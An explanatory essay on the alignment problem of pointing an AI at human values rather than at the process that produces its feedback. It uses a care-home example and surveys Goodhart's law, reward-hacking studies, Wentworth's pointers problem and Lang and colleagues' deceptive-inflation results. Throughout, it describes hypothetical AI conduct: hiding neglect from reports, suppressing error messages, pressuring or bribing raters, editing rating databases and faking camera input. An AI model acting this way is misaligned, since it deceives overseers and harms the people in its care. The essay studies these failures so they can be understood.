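# Aiming an AI at human values rather than at the process that produces its feedback

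## The problem and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Current practice relies heavily on human judgement. People rate what a system does, and training adjusts the system towards whatever earned high ratings. The system receives only a record of each judgement, such as a score or a click. It can fit those records by representing what people value, or by representing how their judgements come to be recorded. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make an AI aim at what people value. It is also unclear how to specify what people value, since they care about many things they will never observe.

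Suppose an AI runs a care home. It draws up the staff rota, orders food and medicines, decides when to call a doctor, and writes a report at the end of each day. Inspectors elsewhere read the report and rate the day, and the developers train the AI on the ratings. Everyone wants the residents to be well. The residents' wellbeing is the *intended target*, which is what the people training the AI want it to bring about, as distinct from any measurement of it. The *feedback process* is everything that leads from the state of the home to the recorded rating, including what the staff wrote down and how carefully the inspector read the report.

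The AI could predict the ratings using either of two internal representations, "the residents are well" or "the inspector will enter a good rating". The second is a *feedback model*, an internal representation of the feedback process. On most days the two agree. When residents have eaten, slept and seen their doctor, the report contains no problems and the rating is good. When there is an outbreak of food poisoning, the report describes it and the rating is bad. The two representations differ when neglect is left out of the report. Suppose a resident lies in bed all day without being turned, nobody records it, and the inspector enters a good rating. An AI that aimed at the residents' welfare would count that day as a failure and try to prevent another, while an AI that aimed at the rating would find nothing to correct and would have some reason to keep later lapses out of the report.

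### Where the representations come from

A *world model* is the part of an agent that represents the world and predicts what will happen. Most of its contents are inferences. Cameras in the home record pixels and the rota lists names and times, but neither records that a resident is in pain. The AI has to infer that from how she moves and what she leaves on her plate. A quantity that a world model infers rather than observes is a *latent variable*. Human world models contain many latent variables too. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the examples of trees, cars and other people's happiness, which people care about but have to infer from raw sense data.

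Current AI systems get most of their world model from *pretraining*. A neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, receives part of a text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a good predictor. The procedure doesn't mark any outcome as desirable. But nurses, relatives, inspectors and regulators have all written about care homes, and a network that predicts their writing well probably represents something about both bedsores and what gets past an inspector. So both representations may exist before the system receives its first rating.

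Inspectors cannot rate every action an AI tries in training, so developers usually collect a sample of ratings and fit a separate program, the *reward model*, to score actions in the inspectors' place. *Reinforcement learning* uses those scores to change the AI by trial and error. The AI acts, the reward model scores the action, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) lists the standard parts of such a system as a policy (the rule that picks actions), a reward signal, and a value function (an estimate of the reward still to come). Some researchers add a model of the environment.

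The reward model and the feedback model are easy to confuse. Developers build the reward model, which sits outside the AI. The feedback model, if there is one, is something the AI has learned, and it may represent the reward model along with the inspectors and the report.

A reward model also adds errors of its own, because it can misdescribe ratings that may already misdescribe the home. It learns from human feedback, which may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true component and a spurious one. In the paper's small worked example, training on the reward lowers the share of outputs that people would truly accept, even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

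### Goodhart's law

The inspectors' rating and the reward model's score are both *proxies*, measurable stand-ins that agree with the intended target in ordinary cases and differ from it in others. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Curse*, a page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives two examples. If a regulator demands capital reserves of 3% under an exact definition, accountants rearrange balance sheets to meet it, and the figure becomes a worse guide to the bank's stability. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write more lines.

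The effect can occur even when nobody cheats. Yudkowsky's page gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are truly worth 10 points each, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are truly worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. None of the estimates is too high or too low on average. Yet the action with the highest estimate is one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because choosing the highest estimate largely means choosing one with a large upward error. The care home case is worse because its errors are not random, and hiding neglect raises the rating every time it works.

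The damage a small error can do depends on how hard the agent selects. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives a simple bound. Suppose the proxy overrates a collection of plans by an amount *c* on average. If the agent ranks the plans by the proxy and chooses at random from the top fraction *f*, the expected overrating of the chosen plan is at most *c*/*f*.

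In the care home, suppose one ordinary plan in a thousand hides neglect and is rated one point too high as a result, so that *c* is 0.001. Choosing from the best-rated tenth of plans overrates the result by at most a hundredth of a point. Choosing from the best-rated thousandth can overrate it by a full point, because that thousandth may consist entirely of plans that hide neglect.

A small difference between the two representations matters more as an AI grows more capable. An AI that can change only the menu and the rota would behave in much the same way whichever representation it aimed at, because it can raise the rating only by improving care. A more capable AI searches many more plans, including some that change the report without changing anything for the residents. The two representations may have differed on only a handful of days in training, but they differ completely on these plans.

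Demski and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and expect them to appear at roughly increasing levels of optimisation. The first is regressional: ratings contain some luck, so the best-rated day was probably a little worse than its rating. The second is causal: inspectors may take a long programme of activities as a sign of a well-staffed home, and an AI that lengthens the programme raises the rating without adding any staff. The third is extremal: reports far more polished than any the inspectors have seen may earn ratings that bear no relation to the home. The fourth is adversarial: some agent, possibly the AI itself, may try to manipulate the inspector. A developer who has dealt with the milder mechanisms may see no sign of the others until the AI is strong enough to cause them.

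Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score in a way that its designers did not intend, and it is easy to produce in small experiments. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent in a toy grid learned from a sensor's reading instead of from what it had actually cleaned, and it found two separate ways to exploit the difference. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the problem typically develops in large models. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

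*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) turns this pattern into a test. Write Ĵ for performance on the proxy and J for independently assessed performance. The warning sign is a stretch of training over which Ĵ rises while J falls. In the care home, J might come from unannounced visits. According to the paper, the test can miss an exploit that is present from the beginning, or one that raises the proxy without changing real performance.

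Goodhart's law is easy to overstate. Stuart Armstrong, in *All I know is Goodhart*, separates the claim that a proxy differs from the target from the stronger claim that maximising the proxy does harm. If all an agent knows is that the proxy's errors are equally likely to run in either direction, maximising the proxy is still its best policy. Yudkowsky's page similarly concedes that when a measured quantity and a desired one follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, choosing the highest measurement will probably bring a lot of the desired quantity. It adds that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the bad outcome. By contrast, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a result from Skalse and colleagues (2022) that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the expected proxy reward while lowering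 the true one. This result does not establish whether training will find a policy that does so.

There is also some evidence that greater capability doesn't always make things worse. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests to pass, then ran held-out tests on the same programs. Both weak and strong models scored near the maximum on the visible tests. The gap between the visible and held-out scores was smaller for the stronger models, though it never reached zero. This seems to be a reason for optimism, with two limits. First, the study compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when developers push a single model harder against the same tests. Second, a program that does the job properly in these tasks also passes the visible tests, so skill raises both scores, whereas the worrying days in the care home are those when concealment earns better feedback than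 care.

### Three questions

Discussions of the problem often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the AI has a concept of what people value, whether anyone can specify that concept, and whether the AI acts on it.

Wentworth's other 2020 essay, *Alignment By Default*, distinguishes having the concept from specifying it, using a thought experiment about a simulation that tracks every molecule in some group of humans. Such a simulation of the care home would predict whatever the residents say and do, so in one sense it would contain all there is to know about their welfare. But nobody could set welfare as a goal inside it without also specifying which arrangements of molecules to look for. Wentworth concludes that pointing to human values is hard, and harder than learning a model that contains them somewhere. A *pointer* is a specification that picks out one thing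 in the world, or one representation in a model, well enough to serve as a goal. Abram Demski's sequel, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), describes the task in machine-learning terms as specifying a loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) for learning human values.

An AI can have the concept without acting on it. Even if it represents the residents' welfare accurately, and its developers know which internal variable carries that information, its choices could still depend on the expected rating. Similarly, a fraudster who preys on the residents' families understands very well what those families want and uses that knowledge against them.

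People often mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another. If a language model explains sensibly why staff should not leave a frail resident unturned, that suggests it has something like the concept, and that plain English goes some way towards specifying it. It is much weaker evidence of what the same model would do with a rota to fill and a report to write. In 2020, Wentworth guessed that there was about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If they did, he thought there was only a 10 to 20% chance that further training on human data would produce an AI that pursued those values. These are one researcher's hunches, and the systems have changed a great deal since, but they imply that most of the difficulty comes after the AI has the concept.

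### How the problem came to be stated

Daniel Dewey gave an early version of the problem in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He objected that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. He proposed "value learners" instead, agents that begin without knowing what they should maximise and whose designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. In 2015 and 2016 Yudkowsky wrote a series of pages for Arbital, an explanatory website. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, he considered how an AI that learns the concept of a strawberry from a person pressing a button might form a concept that is about the button instead. Demski's posts on "stable pointers" to value began in 2017. The second, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), dealt with an AI that learns its world model by prediction and its goal from labelled examples. In 2020 Wentworth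 took the name from Demski and defined the *pointers problem* as that of saying what, in the world or in another world model, corresponds to the latent variables that human values are about. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, published a report on the closely related difficulty of getting an AI to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer.

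## Human values concern things people do not observe

The comfort of the care home's residents is a latent variable, and so is almost everything else that people want. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth works out what this implies for an ideally rational person who makes no mistakes. Any difficulty that arises even for such a person can't be caused by human irrationality.

### A person as a Bayesian agent

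A woman lives abroad while her mother lives in the care home. Wentworth's model would treat the daughter as a *Bayesian* agent, who assigns probabilities to whatever she is unsure of and revises them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Her world model is a causal graph, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Staffing levels affect how often somebody turns her mother in bed, which affects her mother's pain and the contents of the daily report. She reads the report but does not observe the turning or the pain.

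Her *utility function*, *u*, gives a number to every possible state of these variables, with higher numbers for states she prefers. She can't choose a state directly, only an action, such as phoning the manager or paying for an extra carer. For each action, she considers the states that might follow, weights the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results. In symbols, she picks the action *A* that maximises E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A*)], where *X* stands for all the variables in her model and do(*A*) means that she brings the action about herself. This is textbook decision theory. Wentworth adds that *u* depends on latent variables, which make up most of *X*. The daughter cares far more about her mother's pain than about the words in a report.

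The daughter wants her mother to actually be comfortable. An AI that helps her should not aim to raise her estimate of her utility, because a forged report would do that without raising the utility itself. But "comfort" is a variable in her model of the world, and there may be no quantity in the world that matches it. A complete physical description won't work as the input to her utility function either, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. If the AI adopts her model, it inherits her mistakes, but if it uses its own more accurate model, that model may not contain the inputs her utility function needs.

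Wentworth still sees some hope. Trees form a real pattern, and an observer who examines one learns something about the next, so even an alien with a very different world model could recognize the pattern. He expects many human concepts to be like "tree" in this respect, though some will have no counterpart in another world model.

Nobody stores a probability for every fact in the world. To account for this, Wentworth borrows the idea of *lazy evaluation* from programming. A lazy program stores a rule for producing values and computes each value only when it is needed, so a programmer can define an infinite list that takes up very little memory. A person's world model could likewise contain rules for generating towns and people, and fill in the details only when the person needs them to answer a question.

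The agent can also evaluate its utility function lazily. If the function is a sum of many terms and a decision affects only one of them, the agent needs to compare only that term across the options. When the daughter decides whether to pay for a carer, she doesn't estimate the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, because her decision has no predictable effect on him. She may still value his happiness, as a term in her utility function that no decision has ever required her to compute.

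A person can never check some of the terms in her utility function. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would mind if the contractor left your name off, even though you would never find out. The mathematics of utility does not require a person ever to learn what her utility is.

### Atrocities, strangers and ghosts

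Wentworth tests the definition on some awkward cases. In one, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures from different possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of the worlds, a genocide is under way in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures rarely show it, so she usually ranks that world equal to an otherwise similar one without a genocide. When a picture does show mass graves, usually from a news broadcast, she ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news.

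She answered every question honestly. The AI went wrong because it fitted her estimates, and her estimates depended on what the pictures happened to show. It could have drawn her attention to the genocide only if it had already known she would care.

Having her rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of their results may not solve the problem, because she can't work out all the consequences of an action and her beliefs about how the world works may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into her world model at all. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern person asked to judge a plan involving genetic engineering.

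A different difficulty arises when someone cares about things that don't exist. Suppose a man wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't merely want to believe that they are. What should an AI do for him if there are no ghosts? One reader of *The Pointers Problem* replied that the man wants ghosts to be happy if they exist, and can still want this after learning that they don't. That seems right for an isolated wish, so the original example poses little difficulty.

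Demski answered with a harder version, in which a person justifies nearly everything she values by the happiness of her ancestors, whom she believes to be still present. On learning that they are not, she might abandon those values, keep them on some other basis, treat "making the ancestors happy" as a figure of speech, or revise only the values that ancestor worship had distorted. Her old utility function doesn't determine which. Demski concluded that the AI should learn how people think such revisions ought to go, rather than impose a general translation from outside. The worry is that comfort or friendship could be absent from a very different world model, just as the ancestors are absent from ours.

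Demski also thinks an AI should adopt a person's *prior*, the probabilities she assigns before seeing evidence, along with her utility function. She has no reason to accept a plan that looks good only by the AI's beliefs. If she does have reason to trust those beliefs, an AI reasoning from her prior would come to trust them too, so she loses nothing if the AI adopts her prior. He means the prior she would endorse on reflection, since people's actual beliefs are often unreliable.

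The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing *The Pointers Problem*, objected that Wentworth leaves out human learning. On this view the daughter has a prior over many hypotheses, rather than one fixed world model that turns out to be false, and her utility function has to make sense under each hypothesis. In Kosoy's sketch of how this could work, a person has a basic set of states with rewards attached, and only a loose specification of how one state leads to another. Each detailed hypothesis comes with a map from its states to the basic ones, and a detailed state has the same reward as the basic state it maps to.

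Kosoy's proposal removes much of the paradox of a utility function whose inputs come from a wrong model, because a person can be badly wrong today and still have the right hypothesis somewhere in her prior. But it assumes that every hypothesis has a map and that the basic states never change, so it offers less help to someone like Demski's ancestor worshipper, whose basic categories themselves fail. Kosoy considers the pointers problem important but not very new, since De Blanc had already described an "ontological crisis" in which a single agent changes its own *ontology*, the set of things and properties that its world model uses to describe the world.

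### What behaviour leaves open

Watching what people do does not always reveal what they care about, so it is a limited way to avoid these puzzles. Nothing the daughter does affects the stranger in Mumbai, so all her choices are consistent with her caring about him a great deal or not at all.

A less obvious limit applies even to the things she does affect. Suppose she values her mother's comfort at 10 and her mother's pain at 0. She thinks her mother is comfortable on 90% of the days with a clean report and on 20% of the days when the report mentions problems. An extra carer would cost her 1 and raise the chance of a clean report from 60% to 80%, without changing the reports' reliability. Her expected utility is 6.2 without the carer and 6.6 with one, after subtracting the cost, so she hires the carer.

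Now imagine a second woman with the same beliefs who cares only about reports. A clean report is worth 9 to her and a report of problems is worth 2. Her expected utilities are also 6.2 and 6.6, and she pays as well. The numbers 9 and 2 are just the first woman's average utility given each report. In a reply beneath *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth shows that this always works. Write *L* for the latent variables and *O* for the observations, and define a new utility function:

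*u*′(*O*, *A*) = E[*u*(*L*, *O*, *A*) | *O*, do(*A*)]

This function takes only observations and actions as inputs. An agent who maximises it makes the same choices as one who maximises *u*, so no one can tell from an agent's behaviour which of the two it maximises.

The two functions give different values when somebody better informed takes over. Suppose the AI reads a pressure sensor in the mother's bed and knows that she is in pain on a day when the report is clean. The day is worth 0 under the first woman's utility function and 9 under the second's, which does not depend on the sensor reading. An AI that had inferred *u*′ from the daughter's behaviour would have predicted every decision she ever made, but it would still count that day as a success.

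All this holds for someone who never makes a mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the person is. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and covers all her reasoning, habits and biases. The observer knows her behaviour perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

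Any reward function can explain a person's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs her actual behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even for an observer who knows what she would do in every situation, including what she would say about her own values if speech counts as an action.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, is not enough to infer a person's values from her behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. In one very short description, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she gets a reward for whatever she is about to do, and her planner pursues only immediate reward. Any correct account of her must contain enough information to generate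 her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into either of these descriptions. So neither can be much longer than the shortest correct account.

The same reasoning produces a more troubling pair, in which the reward function has its sign reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This pair produces the same behaviour, and its description is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to conclude that a daughter loves her mother rather than that she wants her mother to suffer and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve it.

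Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible account of a person is longer than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the empty ones. This is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments. A sensible account has to record the size of every bias, for instance why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account takes a single character. The sign reversal is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity even without the conjecture.

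However, people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody could derive these beliefs from behaviour alone, and an AI would need some of them too. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a reason to look for a small set of such assumptions.

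Charlie Steiner, another commenter on *The Pointers Problem*, doubts that there is a unique right answer for these assumptions to identify. He compares human values to rational approximations of pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, but neither is *the* rational approximation. Likewise, there are many ways to model a human as wanting things, and an AI can only choose a good model and satisfy the values in it. Steiner thinks this makes the real problem easier in one respect than Wentworth's version, which requires the AI to find the one true utility function.

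Wentworth replied with the example of a robot whose utility function he has written into its code. An observer could ascribe other goals to the same robot by describing it as a circuit or as a collection of parts, yet "the utility function I wrote" still refers to one thing. The analogy is flawed because nobody wrote down a utility function for people, and Steiner seems to have the stronger argument on that point. But his view doesn't remove the pointers problem. Whichever model of the daughter an AI uses, her mother's comfort will be a latent variable in it, and the AI will still need to know what that variable corresponds to.

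### Raters who see part of the state

Developers usually ask people for ratings, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and rarely try to infer values from the whole of someone's behaviour. Wentworth's distinction between utility and a person's estimate of it has an exact counterpart in RLHF.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, suppose that an AI's actions produce a sequence of states with a true return *G*, the total reward a human rater would assign if she knew everything. The rater sees only some observations, forms a belief about which states produced them, and compares two runs by their expected return under that belief, with some random error. The developers fit a reward model as though she had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation and the developers collect unlimited comparisons, they recover not *G*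 but *G*obs, the return the rater would expect given a run's observations, plus a constant. Reinforcement learning then favours the policy with the highest average *G*obs, which may not have the highest average *G*.

The main theorem describes how such a policy fails. The *overestimation* in a run is the amount by which *G*obs exceeds *G*, and the *underestimation* is the amount by which it falls short. The theorem compares a policy that is best by *G*obs but not by *G* with one that is best by *G* but not by *G*obs. It guarantees that the first policy shows *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater than the second policy and increases her average overestimation. It shows overjustification if it actually does worse than the second policy and reduces her average underestimation.

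The average of *G*obs minus the average of *G* equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The first policy looks better than the second but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the first policy. It must therefore have higher average overestimation or lower average underestimation than the second.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, the less familiar failure, to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with a supervisor documenting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The supervisor is better informed, but the research suffers.

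In their example of deceptive inflation, a software assistant has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can stop after the drivers, or it can attempt CUDA either normally or with a command that suppresses error messages. Installing the drivers earns 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 5 plus a penalty *r* for hiding it.

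Suppose half of all attempts succeed and *r* is 5. When the log shows only the drivers, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it stopped. She therefore values such a log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, well above the −4 she gives to a visible failure.

| What the assistant does | True average return | Average return the rater expects |
|---|---|---|
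| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −1 |
| Attempts CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempts CUDA with errors suppressed | 1 | 5 |

Training on her comparisons favours suppressing the errors, although this actually does no better than giving up after the drivers. This happens even if the assistant has no idea that a rater exists. Hiding errors would lose its advantage if she were suspicious enough to put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/(5 + *r*), which is 50% here. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the learned behaviour switched at the threshold given by this formula.

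Her 20% may have been accurate for earlier versions of the assistant, but training changes the assistant while her suspicion stays the same. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect Bayesian who knew exactly which policy she was rating would estimate the average return correctly even if she observed nothing, but they consider that case unrealistic.

Developers who correct for the rater's beliefs can't always recover *G*, even if they know those beliefs exactly, because some differences between return functions cancel out in her expectations. In the example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and both kinds of success are worth 11. If she thinks them equally likely when she sees that log, a return function that assigns 21 to success with errors suppressed and 1 to ordinary success would lead to exactly the same ratings. An AI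 that adopted this function would have a strong reason to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues tried the correction on simulated raters in four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

These results assume a single rater with a belief about every detail of what happened, which no real rater has. Lang and Forré (2025) use a less demanding model in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Their rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether the residents are comfortable or the rooms are tidy, and attaches a value to each. Her rating depends on how far she believes each feature is present. The developers know what she believes when she sees each report and must infer the values from her ratings.

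If every report leads the rater to believe equally strongly that the residents are comfortable and that the rooms are tidy, developers can learn only the combined value of comfort and tidiness from her ratings. They can separate the two values if she also rates a report that makes her think the rooms are tidy but the residents are not comfortable. That report need not be true, as long as the developers know what she believed when she read it. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believes in after seeing some observation.

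Developers don't have a list of anyone's features, but Lang and Forré show that a different set will work if a linear map translates it into the rater's own features in a way that respects her beliefs. They suggest taking such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model, though the paper is theoretical and does not test this. Their method also needs a function that gives how far each feature is really present in each course of events, whatever the rater believes. For comfort, that function would have to connect the daughter's concept to what is going on in her mother's room, which is the correspondence needed to solve Wentworth's problem.

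## What a goal learned from labels can be about

A rating of the care home comes at the end of a chain of causes. The residents are well, so the report records this. The inspector reads the report, believes it and enters a good rating. Software then sends the rating to the training process as a number. An AI trained on these numbers could end up with a goal about any of these five stages, which all match on an ordinary day.

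| The AI's goal | What a capable AI would do | When this differs from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| The residents are well | Improve their care, including where nobody looks | (first stage) |
| The report says they are well | Write a clean report whatever happened | Someone leaves neglect out of the report |
| The inspector believes they are well | Reassure her by any means, such as a persuasive phone call | She misreads the report or has reason to doubt it |
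| Someone enters a good rating | Bribe or threaten her, or use her account | She knows about the neglect and enters a good rating anyway |
| A high number reaches the training process | Change the number in the database | The software loses or alters her rating |

The last four goals all concern the feedback process, but they call for different precautions. An AI with the third goal wants the inspector to be sincerely reassured, so it would have no reason to forge her ratings, and an audit comparing the ratings on file with those she remembers entering would find nothing wrong. An AI with the fifth goal might never falsify a report, because the report doesn't matter once the AI can write the number directly.

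A learned goal can also be about a stage in the chain before the residents' wellbeing, such as good staffing, which usually helps to cause it. An AI whose goal was a full rota would hire carers whether or not they helped the residents. This goal would also be a mistake, but it would give the AI no particular reason to deceive anyone.

### Sense data, causes and labels

Yudkowsky divides the difficulty into two problems. One, covered in the 2016 Arbital article *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, concerns the AI's own inputs. In the article's example, a teacher shows an AI objects and labels each as a strawberry or not, but the AI receives only pixels from a webcam. The teacher means that something causing those pixels is a strawberry, but the AI may learn a goal about the pixels themselves, which it could achieve by putting a picture in front of the webcam. In the care home,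 the same mistake might lead an AI to feed its own cameras old footage of residents eating lunch. Almost no human goal is for an AI to see certain pixels, so the AI's goal has to be about something that causes its sense data.

An AI could learn a goal about the outside world and still pick the wrong cause of its labels. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky imagines two people teaching an AI about strawberries. One places objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and the other presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry. The strawberry, her belief that she sees one and the button press are all outside the AI, and a concept based on any of them would separate the positive examples from the negative ones. Her belief and the button press may even separate them better, because they also account for her mistakes.

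The three concepts lead to different behavior once the AI can make objects of its own. If its concept is "whatever she takes for a strawberry", a realistic plastic one would satisfy it. If its concept is "whatever presses the button", it could build a small robot to press it. Adding a third person with an override button makes the chain longer but doesn't solve the problem, since a capable AI could model that person and deceive or bypass them too.

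### Testing what the label means

A capable AI that was unsure what its ratings meant might test the possible explanations as a scientist would, by looking for an experiment whose outcome they predict differently. Suppose it has noticed that a good rating could mean either that the residents are well or that the report is clean. It leaves a resident unturned for a day and files a clean report. The inspector enters a good rating, which favours the second explanation. On another day the report is full of problems, but the AI uses the inspector's account to enter a good rating itself. It receives a high number, which suggests that its feedback depends on the rating entered rather than on the report.

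These results are sound evidence about what produces high ratings. But the developers wanted the rating to give information about the residents, and the experiments interfere with how that information reaches the rating. Yudkowsky concludes that a test on real examples will always favour the stage further down the chain. A more capable AI makes this worse because it can set up more situations in which the stages differ.

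He suggests that the AI could instead ask people about detailed hypothetical cases. This helps because a description can include what the inspector would have missed. If the description said that a resident was not turned but the report was clean, she would call it a bad day, although she would have given that same day a good rating. This only works if the AI describes the case fully and she understands it. An AI that already aimed at her approval would have a reason to leave out the part about the resident.

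### What a solution would have to demonstrate

Arbital's page on causal goals proposes a "toy" version of the problem, which it describes as still pretty difficult. The task is to exhibit an algorithm that

- has a causal model of its environment;
- can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of sense data;
- can learn a goal concept and pursue it;
- could deceive its own senses or make fake objects;
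- pursues only the goal about causes, even when it could deceive itself.

The fifth condition is informative only if the fourth holds, because an AI with no way to fake a strawberry would fetch real ones whichever concept it had learned.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a more exact set-up, which nobody had tested when the page was written. Latent variables *E*₁ to *E*ₙ describe the environment, and *E*₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a complicated percept *S*, which stands in for a camera image, and a simple reward *R*. In the first phase of training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that only *E*₁ to *E*ₘ can vary. While the rest are zero, *R* equals *E*₁, so the agent gets reward by producing apricots. The designers then lift the restriction, and the agent can use some of the remaining variables to get reward more easily, with no apricot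 on the plate.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would presumably produce apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier methods in the second. A successful agent would have to use its new range of actions to produce apricots more effectively, which rules out an agent that passes only because its designers switched off its learning. The set-up must also let the agent interfere with every part of *S*. Otherwise some part of the camera image might always track the apricot, and an agent that aimed at the image would seem to succeed.

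Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that this framing was specific enough. In a comment on Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, the parent page of both strawberry problems, he wrote that it would be hard to think clearly about these problems, or even to tell which were real, without saying what a goal is, what a concept is and roughly what the whole system looks like. Yudkowsky replied that a concept sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, and a goal concept picks out the states that an agent tries to bring about. He thought this was clear enough for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, but conceded that a separable goal is harder to define in a neural network trained by reinforcement.

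The concession matters because developers train neural networks, and nobody can simply inspect one for the "goal concept" that the third condition requires. The fifth condition is easier to apply because it concerns behaviour. An experimenter can give a network the chance to fake its evidence and watch what it does, without first settling what a goal is.

### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of mind have a similar problem about what makes an internal state about one link in a causal chain rather than another. They call it the *distality problem*, or the problem of distal content. When a frog snaps at a fly, light from the fly has formed an image on the frog's retina, and signals from the retina have produced a state in its brain. That state could be about the fly or about the retinal image. The answer determines what counts as a mistake. If the state is about a fly-shaped image, a frog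 that snaps at a pellet has made no error, just as an AI that aims at clean reports makes no error when a clean report hides neglect.

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* separates this from the question of which property the animal attributes to the thing outside. Some theories take the frog's state to mean "food" and others take it to mean "small dark moving thing", according to a review of Karen Neander's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An AI's goal could be uncertain in the same way. It might concern the residents themselves, and so give the AI no reason to falsify anything, but the goal might be for them to be clean and quiet, whereas the developers wanted them to be well.

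The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes several theories that start from biological function. On Fred Dretske's account, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He discussed bacteria whose tiny magnets guide them down to oxygen-free mud. The magnets arguably have the function of indicating the mud, but also of indicating the local magnetic field. Because the bacteria have only one way of detecting the mud, nothing determines which of the two the magnets represent.

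Dretske's answer was that an internal state is about an object only if the system can detect that object in several ways and can learn new ones. Garson illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or sound and can learn to recognise it by smell. No fixed list of sights, sounds and smells covers everything that can trigger the rat's internal state, so the snake is the only constant thing the state can be about.

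This kind of answer helps when an AI learns about the residents in many ways. Suppose one internal state responds to the cameras, the pharmacy orders and the night staff's notes, and later comes to respond to a new bed sensor. That state is more plausibly about the residents than about any one of these sources. But the answer helps less with the AI's goal. However varied its evidence about the residents, the AI learns which days are good only through the rating, like the bacterium with one magnet.

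Neander argues that evolution selected the frog's visual system for responding to retinal images because this was a means of responding to things outside the frog, so the frog's visual state represents the thing outside. Garson reports an objection from the philosopher Peter Schulte that this rule can pick out something too far back in the causal chain. If toads need potassium, and hunt a certain insect only when it has turned red from eating potassium, the rule seems to imply that the toad's visual state represents potassium. Under a similar rule, an AI's goal might be about the staffing that keeps the residents well rather than about the residents.

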